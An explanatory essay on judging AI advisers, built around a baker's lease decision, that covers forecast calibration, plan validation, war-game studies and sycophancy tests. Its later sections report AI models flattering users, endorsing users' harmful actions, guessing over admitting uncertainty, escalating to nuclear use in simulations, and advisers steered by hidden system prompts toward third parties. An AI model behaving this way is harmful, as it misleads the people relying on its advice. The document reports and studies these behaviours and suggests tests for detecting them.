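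The Metaculus tournaments give some idea of the size of the error. Analysts there corrected the bots' probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past forecasts and their outcomes. If an adviser's 90% forecasts come true only 70% of the time, the curve lowers 90% towards 70%. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the correction improved the bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions.

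These gains, which the synthesis calls small, are roughly what would come from correcting an adviser whose stated probabilities were all about 13 points too high, since 0.13² is about 0.017. An error of that size would matter to the baker if the adviser said 50%, because the true chance could be 37%, below her break-even point.

Some errors are much larger. Bot makers described systems that mistook an open question for a settled one and gave a nearly certain forecast. To limit the damage, 38% of the prize winners in autumn 2025 capped their forecasts, for example by never going above 95%. Winners who used caps tended to score higher than those who didn't. This doesn't prove that the caps raised their scores, but such an effect would make sense under scoring rules that penalize confident mistakes heavily.

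Asking several times can also help. In the same tournament, 86% of the winners combined multiple forecasts. The baker could ask the adviser her question five times in separate conversations and take the middle answer. If the answers range from 45% to 80%, she should not treat any of them as precise.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why models state things they don't know. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 30% sure of an answer, guessing has an expected score of 0.3 points, while saying "I don't know" scores 0. Developers who train and select models by such tests therefore favour models that guess.

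When OpenAI published the paper, it compared two of its models on a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A ranking by correct answers alone would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

The paper's remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model raises its expected score by answering only when its confidence is above 75%.

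This explanation applies more to factual questions than to forecasts, where a percentage already leaves room for doubt, but forecasts also depend on facts. If the adviser doesn't know the typical rent on the baker's street, it may invent a figure and then calculate a plausible 70% from it. The baker should check the main facts behind the estimate as well as the estimate itself.

### Questions that resolve too late

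The baker's lease would run for ten years, and she can't wait that long to find out whether the adviser is calibrated. A researcher can instead backtest the system by asking it about past events and giving it only the information available at the time. This can produce hundreds of scored forecasts in an afternoon, including long-range ones.

The difficulty is leakage, where the system has access to the answer. Suppose the baker asks about shops that opened in her town five years ago. The model's training data may include reports of their closures, or a search may return an old review page that someone has since updated with "now closed". Telling the model to ignore this information doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which models told to act as if they had no knowledge of the outcome had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models that actually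 had none.

Even a little leakage can change a result. The synthesis describes a backtest in which AIA Forecaster scored 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median (lower is better). Complete leakage on fewer than 3% of the questions would be enough to turn a true score of 0.111 into 0.108. The developers found leakage in 1.65% of search results. The share of questions affected may differ, and many of the leaks may not have revealed the answer, but the lead was small enough for leakage to be a concern.

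In another backtest, on 177 Metaculus questions, an AI system had a Brier score of 0.0934 and the human crowd had 0.0952. The system was ahead only after Platt scaling, which the researchers had not applied to the crowd's forecasts, and a later informal check on different questions failed to reproduce the result. A backtest is safer if the model's training data end before the events and its search tool cannot return pages published later. A live test is better still, if there is time for one.

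Consistency checks need no outcomes at all. Related probabilities have to fit together, so the baker can ask several related questions in separate conversations and compare the answers:

- The chances that the shop will and won't make a profit in its second year must add up to 100%. If the adviser gives 70% and 45%, at least one is wrong.
- The chance that a supermarket opens across the road by 2028 can't be higher than the chance that it opens by 2030.
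- The overall chance of success must match the chances in the separate cases. If there is a 50% chance that the supermarket opens, and the shop has a 40% chance of success if it does and 80% if it doesn't, the overall chance is 60%. An adviser that gave these numbers and also said 70% has contradicted itself.

An inconsistency proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence that the answers are right. An adviser can consistently overstate every shop's prospects, and one that says 50% to every yes/no question passes the first check. Forethought, writing about simulated scenarios, treats backtesting, consistency checks and comparison with expert judgement as partial substitutes for outcomes.

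Researchers can also score long-range forecasters on the questions that resolve early. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about long-term dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. This result gives no reason to prefer either group's long-term forecasts, and it can't establish that those forecasts are accurate.

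A good record on short questions may fail to carry over for several reasons, the first of which is time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that most of the ForecastBench questions resolved so far were those with the shortest horizons, and the Metaculus Cup looks only four months ahead. A forecaster can do well over a few months by assuming that little will change, but the neighbourhood, interest rates and the baker's competitors may all change over ten years.

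Forecasting skill also depends on the subject. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the technical report on the system in the backtest above, criticizes the main tests for including questions about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. Doing well on those may be little evidence that a system can answer questions about bakeries. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year, possibly because they rely on historical rates in a field that has been speeding up.

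An AI's accuracy can also depend on the form of the question. The baker wants a conditional forecast of what will happen if she signs the lease. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Newer systems have probably improved, but the experts interviewed still thought them worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

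The baker can build a more relevant record herself. If she runs a market stall in the new neighbourhood before signing, she can ask the adviser each week for the chance that takings will exceed a certain amount, that a particular loaf will sell out, and that flour will cost more the following month. Three questions a week would give her about 50 scored forecasts in four months, though they would be spread over several probabilities and not fully independent. These forecasts would test the adviser on her own customers and prices, but not on what happens to the street in year eight of the lease.

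## Checking whether a plan works and fits what the person wants

The adviser's 70% figure assumes the shop opens on time with working ovens, so the baker also needs a plan that gets her there. She has to check that she can carry out the steps in the order given and that they end with an open shop. Software can check this for some plans. She also has to check that the shop is the one she wanted, and only she can say what that is. For example, she may hope a second shop will pay for a manager and give her more time with her children, but a workable plan could have her starting at three every morning.

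### How a validator checks a plan

A formal planning task consists of the facts that are true at the start, a list of possible actions, and a goal. The facts that are true at any moment make up the state. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Researchers usually write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

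The baker's opening could look like this:

| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the lease | None | She has the premises |
| Upgrade the electricity supply | She has the premises | The supply can power the ovens |
| Install the ovens | She has the premises, and the supply can power the ovens | The ovens work |
| Train the staff | The ovens work | The staff are trained |
| Open the shop | The ovens work, and the staff are trained | The shop is open |

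None of these effects is true at the start, and the goal is for the shop to be open. A validator is a program that checks a plan against such a description:

1. It begins with the starting state.
2. It looks up the preconditions of the next action. If one is false, it rejects the plan and reports which one.
3. Otherwise it updates the state with the action's effects and moves on to the next action.
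4. After the last action, it checks whether the goal is true.

Suppose the adviser's plan is to sign the lease, install the ovens, upgrade the power supply, train the staff and open. The validator accepts the first step but rejects the second, because the supply can't power the ovens yet. If the adviser swaps the second and third steps, the plan passes.

A validator can check a plan only against the description it is given. If nobody wrote down that the shop needs a hygiene inspection, the validator will accept a plan without one. The table also leaves out time and money, so the validator would accept a plan in which the electrician comes in December, after the baker has missed most of the Christmas trade. PDDL can express durations and quantities, but somebody has to supply them.

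### Whether language models can plan

Several influential studies in the early 2020s found that language models could not reliably solve even simple planning tasks. A common test was Blocksworld, in which a program rearranges stacks by moving one block at a time. In one widely used set of problems, every task had at most five blocks and could be solved in 16 steps or fewer. Models did worse when researchers replaced meaningful names such as "block" with random strings, which suggested that they were imitating familiar text.

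Newer models have overturned that conclusion. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated tasks, so they could not have seen the answers in training. The tasks covered eight areas, including deliveries, lifts and planetary rovers, and some Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks. Each model had one attempt per task and no other software, and a validator called VAL checked every plan. The paper compared the models with classical planners, which are programs that search systematically for a valid sequence of actions. It then repeated the test with all the names replaced by random strings.

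| System | Tasks solved with ordinary names | Tasks solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (the strongest classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Disguising the names doesn't affect a classical planner, which never uses their meaning. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguised names, so it was still relying partly on familiar words. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer. In its written reasoning, it sometimes recognised a well-known puzzle despite the new names, which may have helped. But in the four areas it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks.

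Gemini's lead over the classical planner Scorpion Maidu is small and depends on the mix of tasks. Gemini solved all 45 tasks about collecting spanners, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but Gemini solved only 16 of the 45 rover tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The models also used far more computing power than the planners, which ran on a single processor core with a limit of 30 minutes per task.

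Gemini still failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and a user without a validator might not have known which ones. The baker's five-step plan is much easier to get right than one with hundreds of steps, so her adviser is more likely to leave out a fact about her shop than to lose track of the order of the steps.

### Having a solver make the plan

A language model can also leave the planning to a classical planner, often called a solver. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which the language model turns a request in ordinary language into a formal task. A solver looks for a plan, and a validator reports any errors. The model uses these reports to correct the formal task, for up to four rounds, then translates the solver's plan back into ordinary language.

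The researchers tested this on sets of 50 problems and averaged the results of three runs. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 49.3% to 100% on logistics problems and from 21.3% to 90.0% on problems about moving crates between depots. Gemini 3 Flash did not improve, because it already solved about 97% of them without help. The method therefore helps most when a model is weak at planning, and a buyer would need to test whether it helps a particular adviser.

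The solver also failed to help GPT-5.4 with trip planning, where the success rate was 5.3% without it and 3.3% with it. When the researchers looked into the low scores on this test, they found that the answer key counted a travel day as a day in both cities, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only in the city the traveller was leaving. A solver can't determine what a traveller means by "three days in Rome", so it can produce a plan that is correct under the model's interpretation but not the traveller's.

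The baker should therefore ask to see the formal task in plain words before she looks at the plan, as a short list of what the adviser believes is true, what each step requires and what counts as success. She might notice at once that the list includes "the shop is open" when she meant "the shop is open and I work there no more than two days a week".

### Whether the plan fits the person

People rarely state everything they want. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 AI systems plan trips when some of the traveller's needs are unstated. The researchers invented a consistent world of 375 cities, with flights, hotels, attractions and hire cars, and wrote 533 requests that had a solution. Most requests described the traveller, for example as elderly or travelling with children, but didn't mention the facilities that kind of traveller needed, which the researchers had set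 out in a fixed list. A program then checked each finished trip against exact rules.

GPT-5.6 did best:

| Check | Share of tasks on which GPT-5.6 passed |
|---|---|
| It invented no flights, hotels, attractions or cars | 94.9% |
| The traveller could reach each place in time and during opening hours | 86.3% |
| The trip met all the traveller's stated and unstated needs | 50.7% |
| The plan passed every check that applied | 46.2% |

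The median system passed every check on only 6.6% of the solvable tasks. GPT-5.6's main weakness was unstated needs, and it missed at least one on 53.7% of the tasks that had any. Every solvable task had a reference plan that passed all the checks, so the low scores were not caused by impossible requests.

Qi and colleagues also included 267 impossible requests, such as a trip that cost more than the budget. GPT-5.6 refused 97.0% of these and gave the correct reason. This is encouraging for the baker, who would rather be told that she can't open by September than be given a plan that won't work.

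The result on unstated needs is harder to apply to real travellers. A fixed list of needs treats all elderly travellers alike, although one may need a lift and another may want to climb a mountain. The systems had tools for searching and for submitting a plan, but none for asking the traveller a question. An adviser could do better if it asked questions or if the traveller said more at the start. The researchers could not test Claude models because these were unavailable where they ran the experiment.

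Financial planning raises a similar problem over a much longer period. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write the request they would send to an AI about spending and investing. The researchers then simulated people from age 22 to 89. For each year of a simulated life, they took a request from someone in a similar position, filled in the simulated person's figures and sent it to GPT-5.2. They applied the advice, drew that year's pay and investment returns at random, and moved on to the next year.

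The advice was sound on saving. Almost everyone who followed it had a substantial reserve by age 30, while more than a fifth of the real respondents in every age group had less than $10,000. The advice also put most investments into diversified funds and reduced the share in stocks after age 45, which is closer to what economists recommend than what most respondents were doing.

The advice adapted poorly when circumstances changed. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and the advice had them cut their spending by about half too, even though they had savings for such an emergency. In the economists' own model, spending barely fell after a job loss.

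GPT-5.2 also let investments drift from their target mix. Suppose a person wants 60% of her savings in stocks, and a good year raises the share to 66%. An adviser that rebalances would sell some stocks to return to 60%, but GPT-5.2's advice usually left the share unchanged. The researchers suggest that this was because the advice mostly covered new savings rather than existing ones. The model also had no memory of the previous year's advice, so it could not compare the result with an earlier plan.

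More detailed requests fixed some of these problems. The respondents' questions were often very short. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* gives the example of someone who asked where to invest $50 now and $25 a month afterwards. The researchers wrote a request that fully described the person's finances, stated assumptions about the economy and asked for professional advice. With this request, spending fell less after a job loss, but the drift in investments stayed the same.

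The advice also put a smaller share in stocks when women wrote the request than when men did. About two-thirds of this gap came from differences in what women and men wrote. The rest appeared when the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to otherwise identical requests. The article notes that this remaining difference could reflect a reasonable inference about people's circumstances or a bias learned from training data. A user can run the same test by changing one detail that shouldn't matter and asking again.

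The study simulated people's lives and judged the advice by an economic theory of how people should save. It cannot show whether real people would follow the advice or be happier if they did.

Two people in Wang and Liu's interviews got travel plans from ChatGPT that didn't fit their needs. One was due to land in Salt Lake City at 10 pm for a trip to Yellowstone, but ChatGPT planned the arrival as if it were daytime. Another found the first plan for a two-week trip to Japan too general and told ChatGPT to ask more detailed questions. ChatGPT asked them and then produced a day-by-day itinerary. The baker can likewise ask the adviser which facts about her would change the plan most, and provide them before it writes the plan.

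### What to do without a validator

Most plans for a business or a life have no formal description, and writing one may take longer than following the plan. The baker can still check parts of the plan.

She can start by turning the plan into claims that somebody can confirm. "Open in September" might depend on the landlord handing over the keys in June, the electrician being free in July, the supplier delivering ovens within three weeks and two new bakers being available in August. She can check each of these with a phone call. If the plan depends on ten such claims, each 95% likely to be true and independent of the others, the chance that all ten are true is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). Confirming three of them raises it to about 70%, and if she finds that one is false, she has time to change the plan.

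She should also ask when the plan would fail. She could say, "Suppose the shop has closed after a year. What are the most likely reasons, and what would I have seen first?" The adviser might answer that sales were too low in the first winter and that she could have seen this by the end of January. She can then decide in advance what to do if January's takings fall below a certain amount. This matters because, as the financial advice shows, an adviser that plans well for normal conditions may respond badly to a shock.

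An independent critique can find problems that the adviser missed. The baker could start a new conversation with another AI system and give it the plan and the facts about her shop, but not the first adviser's arguments. A model from a different company is better, because a second copy of the same model may overlook the same things. Someone who has opened a bakery would be better still, especially for local facts that neither system has.

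She should pay more attention to the specific objections in a critique than to any overall score. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the same set of GPT-5.4's plans three times. On one type of problem, the share it marked as correct varied by 12 percentage points between gradings, and the average variation was 6.8 points. This happened even though GPT-5-mini had the correct answers to compare with, which the baker's critic won't have. The researchers also warn that a model which can't solve a problem may not recognise a correct solution. She can check an objection such as "the ovens need a three-phase supply and the lease says the building has single-phase" by looking at the lease.

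Debate extends critique by having one system argue for the plan and another argue against it. Each replies to the other, and the baker decides who is right. The idea is that she may be able to judge a flaw once it is pointed out, even if she couldn't find it herself. For example, if the first system says that the street has enough customers, the second might reply that the figure comes from before the railway station closed, and she can check when it closed.

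Debate works less well when the argument doesn't lead to anything she can check. She may then side with the more persuasive system, and if both learned the same outdated rent figure, neither will challenge it. The system arguing against the plan will produce objections even if the plan is excellent, so a long list proves little. She can have the systems swap sides and repeat the debate. The evidence probably favours opening if whichever system argues for it wins each time, but if the same system wins on both sides, she has mostly learned which one argues better.

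### War and other one-off crises

A government planning a blockade can't try a small one first, and it can't compare a simulated crisis with the real one until it has acted.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach those humans, so researchers have used war games to study how the models behave.

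In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and accidents occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

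Claude used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller weapons for use on the battlefield) or went further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It played only a few games of each kind, and the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, the result is a reason not to judge an adviser for emergencies by how it behaves in calm conditions.

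The models in the games usually predicted their opponents fairly well, but their forecasts could still fail at the worst moment. In two games with deadlines, Gemini had observed that GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it carried out, and it predicted restraint again just before GPT-5.2 launched a major nuclear attack. As with short-range forecasts, a forecaster that assumes little will change can score well on average and still miss the most important move.

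Jensen and colleagues used single questions instead of long games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about whether to escalate a crisis. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and, in some versions, added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike. They gave each version to eight models five times, with the answers in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

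In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in only 1.9% of its answers. That is far below the rates in Payne's games, but the comparison is loose because the models were different and a long game gives a conflict many chances to escalate. Neither set of rates is a reliable estimate of what a model would advise in a real crisis.

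The lack of consistency is a bigger problem for anyone seeking advice. Only the order of the options changed, yet all five answers agreed on just 43% of the escalation questions. A leader who asked again could have received a different recommendation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This could reflect real differences between countries' positions or a stereotype, and the researchers say they cannot tell which from their design. The language a model reasons in can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

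Researchers cannot grade the models' recommendations in these studies, because no one knows the right answer to an invented nuclear crisis. Comparing the models with human experts is a partial substitute. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier war game between the United States and China in which language models could be more aggressive than national security experts. The experts may have been wrong too, but a government that sees a large difference has reason to find out why before it relies on the model.

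A government can at least reject advice that changes for no good reason. It can ask several models the same question many times, reorder the options, reword the question and remove the countries' names. It should also let the models suggest their own options, since a fixed list may leave out the best one. If the recommendation switches between a blockade and negotiations, the models give the government no basis for choosing. A recommendation that stays the same throughout these tests may still be wrong.

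A simulated scenario can still expose a weakness in a plan. Suppose a government is choosing between a full blockade and inspecting some of the ships. An adviser might describe a scenario in which the rival's navy escorts a cargo ship past the government's forces. Officials can ask what they would do next under each plan, whether their forces could do it, and whether they could still back down. If the full blockade would force them to either fire or retreat publicly, they have found a serious flaw, even without knowing how likely the escort is. Naval officers and diplomats can check whether the scenario is plausible, and the government can change its orders before any ship sails.

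## Testing for flattery and for loyalty to someone else

Suppose the baker tells her adviser that she has dreamed of a second shop for years, and it puts the chance of success at 70%. She can't tell how much of that figure comes from the shop's prospects and how much from her dream. She also can't tell whether the adviser recommends a lease because the terms are good or because the landlord pays for the recommendation. She can learn a good deal about both by asking again, changing one detail of the question at a time.

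### How training on approval produces flattery

When developers train a language model on people's ratings, a common method works like this:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answers people pick.
4. Training adjusts the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

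Nobody in this process asks for flattery. But suppose that when two answers are equally good, people pick the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time. A standard reward model turns this into a score advantage of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. Training usually balances the score against a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the strength of the penalty is β, full training has this effect:

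odds of agreeing afterwards = odds of agreeing before × e^(0.2/β)

With β at 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4 times, so a model that agreed half the time now agrees 88% of the time. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this effect (the method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). It proposes a change to training that stops the model from agreeing with users' views more often than it did before.

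Raters' preference for agreement is weak and uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human ratings. In one from Anthropic, raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected ratings in five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. The ratings could still do harm, because a model may learn from such cases that agreement in general earns a higher score.

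*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that flattery is built into the question "Which answer is better?" and that collecting more answers to it cannot remove the flattery. The Community Alignment data counts against this. When users made moral claims that did not hold up, the preferred answers in Community Alignment leaned slightly against agreeing, while those on Chatbot Arena leaned towards agreeing by 23.4 points. The amount of flattery seems to depend a great deal on who rates the answers and what they think their task is.

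Besides ratings, flattery can come from the language models that developers use as graders, because a grader that rewards empathy or supportiveness may end up rewarding agreement. In an experiment on one small model, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that grading rules that emphasised these values led to about 3 points more wrongful agreement than rules that played them down. Putting a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, raising wrongful agreement by about 7 points across 14 finished models. An adviser that remembers the baker's hopes may therefore flatter her more than one that knows nothing about her.

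### Why a pleased user is poor evidence

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some testers had noticed before the release that the model seemed slightly "off". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI went ahead because users in trials rated the new version well. Those ratings were the same kind of evidence as the clicks that had helped cause the problem.

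The baker may give an answer a thumbs-up within minutes, but she won't know for a year or more whether her shop is making a profit. Her rating can show that the answer was clear and polite, but not that it was good advice.

Experienced raters have a similar difficulty. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked people who give advice at work, such as teachers and counsellors, to rate answers to posts about self-discipline without knowing who wrote them. GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. It may have given better advice while also being more sycophantic, or its sycophancy may have raised its other scores. We can't tell which from the ratings alone.

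### The study in Science

The most prominent evidence on flattering advice comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* appeared in *Science* in March. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-7B, three of Meta's Llama models and two from the French company Mistral. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

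On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points rather than a ratio. On 3,027 general requests for advice, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models were 48 points higher, at about 87%. The models sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where people asked whether they were in the wrong and the community had said they were. They also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set describing harmful behaviour, such as lying and forging a signature.

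HealthDay (2026) gives the example of someone who found no bins in a park and hung their rubbish on a tree. The most popular Reddit reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

The rates exclude answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. On the general requests, only 885 of the median model's 3,027 answers remained. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the excluded answers in different ways, but the exact percentages depend on how those answers are counted.

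They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

| Effect of the approving reply, compared with the disapproving one | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
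|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones. Participants in the first and third experiments also trusted the approving system 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not weaken its effect on their judgement.

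The experiments compared approval with disapproval, and no group went without advice. Both chatbots used for real conflicts were GPT-4o, one instructed to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The results therefore show that the adviser's stance matters, but they can't show whether an ordinary chatbot leaves people worse off than no chatbot.

### When flattering advice still helps

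In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions with no chat, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot and some after talking to a more flattering one.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. Yet on average it moved people away from their leanings, and on questions with a correct answer it made them more accurate. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that it would push people further towards their leanings. The more flattering chatbot moved people away from their leanings less, but it did not make their choices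 more extreme than they were without a chat.

This is likely because the chatbot also supplied facts and counterarguments that participants had missed. The decisions were short and mostly involved small sums, so people probably had less pride at stake than in a quarrel with a friend. Neither study covers a decision like the baker's, where she may care deeply about one answer but also lack important facts.

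The two studies also differ on what users want. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred approval to disapproval, while participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like some validation but not want more than ordinary chatbots already give.

A flattering adviser's "no" can be more informative than its "yes". Suppose half of the shops people ask about are good prospects, and the adviser recommends opening in 95% of the good cases and 80% of the bad ones. A recommendation to open raises the chance that a shop is a good prospect only from 50% to 54%, while a recommendation against opening lowers it to 20%.

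### What newer models do

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four newer systems on Reddit conflicts, using both the consumer apps and the APIs, the connections that software developers use. They counted how often the systems validated the user, softened criticism, accepted the user's account of the situation, and told both sides of a dispute that they were not at fault.

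| System | Rate of sycophantic behaviour in the app | Rate through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

These rates are not comparable with the 51% in the *Science* study, because softened criticism may be tact, but they do suggest that sycophancy remains common. Published tests may not reflect what the public sees, since most researchers use APIs while the public uses apps, which often add hidden instructions and other features. The difference between API and app results also varies with the behaviour tested. DeepSeek cleared both sides of a dispute in 82.3% of cases through the API but in only 43.0% in the app.

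### Tests a user can run

The baker should run these tests in the app she actually uses, with the memory feature switched off and a new conversation for each version of a question. She should repeat each version a few times, because answers vary by chance. If she then repeats a test with memory on, she can see whether the adviser flatters her more when it has stored information about her.

She can begin by asking about a dispute from both sides. Suppose she and the landlord disagree about who should pay to upgrade the electricity supply. She describes the dispute and asks who is in the right, first as the baker and then as the landlord, keeping the facts the same and changing only who "I" refers to. If the adviser says the asker is right both times, it is siding with whoever asks. If it says both times that the answer depends on a clause in the lease, it has passed, and she should read the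 clause.

Next, she can ask the same question in three separate conversations, saying in one that she is leaning towards opening the shop, in another that she is leaning against it, and giving no preference in the third. Her preference has very little bearing on how many people on that street buy bread, so the probability should hardly change. If it is 70% when she is keen and 35% when she is reluctant, the adviser is fitting its estimate to her preference, and the two answers fall on opposite sides of her 40% break-even point. She should also compare the arguments, since an adviser can keep the number steady and still mention only the points that favour her preference.

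She can also hide which plan is hers. She gives the adviser her own plan and one from her accountant, labels them A and B, and asks which is better and why. She then swaps the labels and the order and asks again, because some models favour whichever option comes first. Finally, she reveals which plan is hers and repeats the question. If her plan wins only then, the adviser is flattering her. Her plan may still be good if it loses the blind comparison, but she will have criticisms that the adviser might have left out if she had said the plan was hers.

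A user can test whether an adviser gives way under pressure by disputing a correct answer. The baker asks for her break-even chance, and the adviser correctly says 40%. She replies that she is sure it is 60%, without giving a reason. A good adviser shows her the calculation again. She should also try a real correction, such as a loss of 60,000 instead of 40,000, which raises the break-even chance to 50%. An adviser that still says 40% after that is stubborn, which is no better than being sycophantic.

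A model can pass this last test and still flatter people. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found that small recent models almost never gave way to pushback or accepted a false premise, but they often found both sides of the same dispute not at fault. The second result is based on only ten conflicts, so the exact rates mean little. Still, it makes sense that models would do better when they have a fact to defend than when they have to judge who behaved badly.

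The baker might also ask twice, once calmly and once while describing how exhausted she is and how desperate for a change. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) tested six commercial models on premature decisions. Claude Opus became more cautious with distressed users, unlike the other five. In one example, it asked whether the user wanted to go to the new place or to escape from the old one. An AI can reasonably be warmer towards an upset user, but it shouldn't give the same shop a higher chance of success because she is upset.

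### When the adviser serves someone else

An adviser with divided loyalty can pass all of these tests. If it recommends the same property company's premises whether the baker is keen or reluctant, calm or upset, its answers look consistent. To detect the divided loyalty, she has to vary the seller instead of her own wishes.

Advertising is the most visible source of divided loyalty. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States. It said it would label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence ChatGPT's recommendations. Anthropic said the same month that Claude would stay ad-free. Such promises are useful because outsiders can check them, but they don't measure whether the advice favors someone other than the user.

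They also don't cover the many businesses that build their own advisers on these models. Such a business writes a system prompt, which contains instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that users normally don't see. A property company could instruct its adviser to mention the company's own premises first, or to leave out the service charge unless someone asks.

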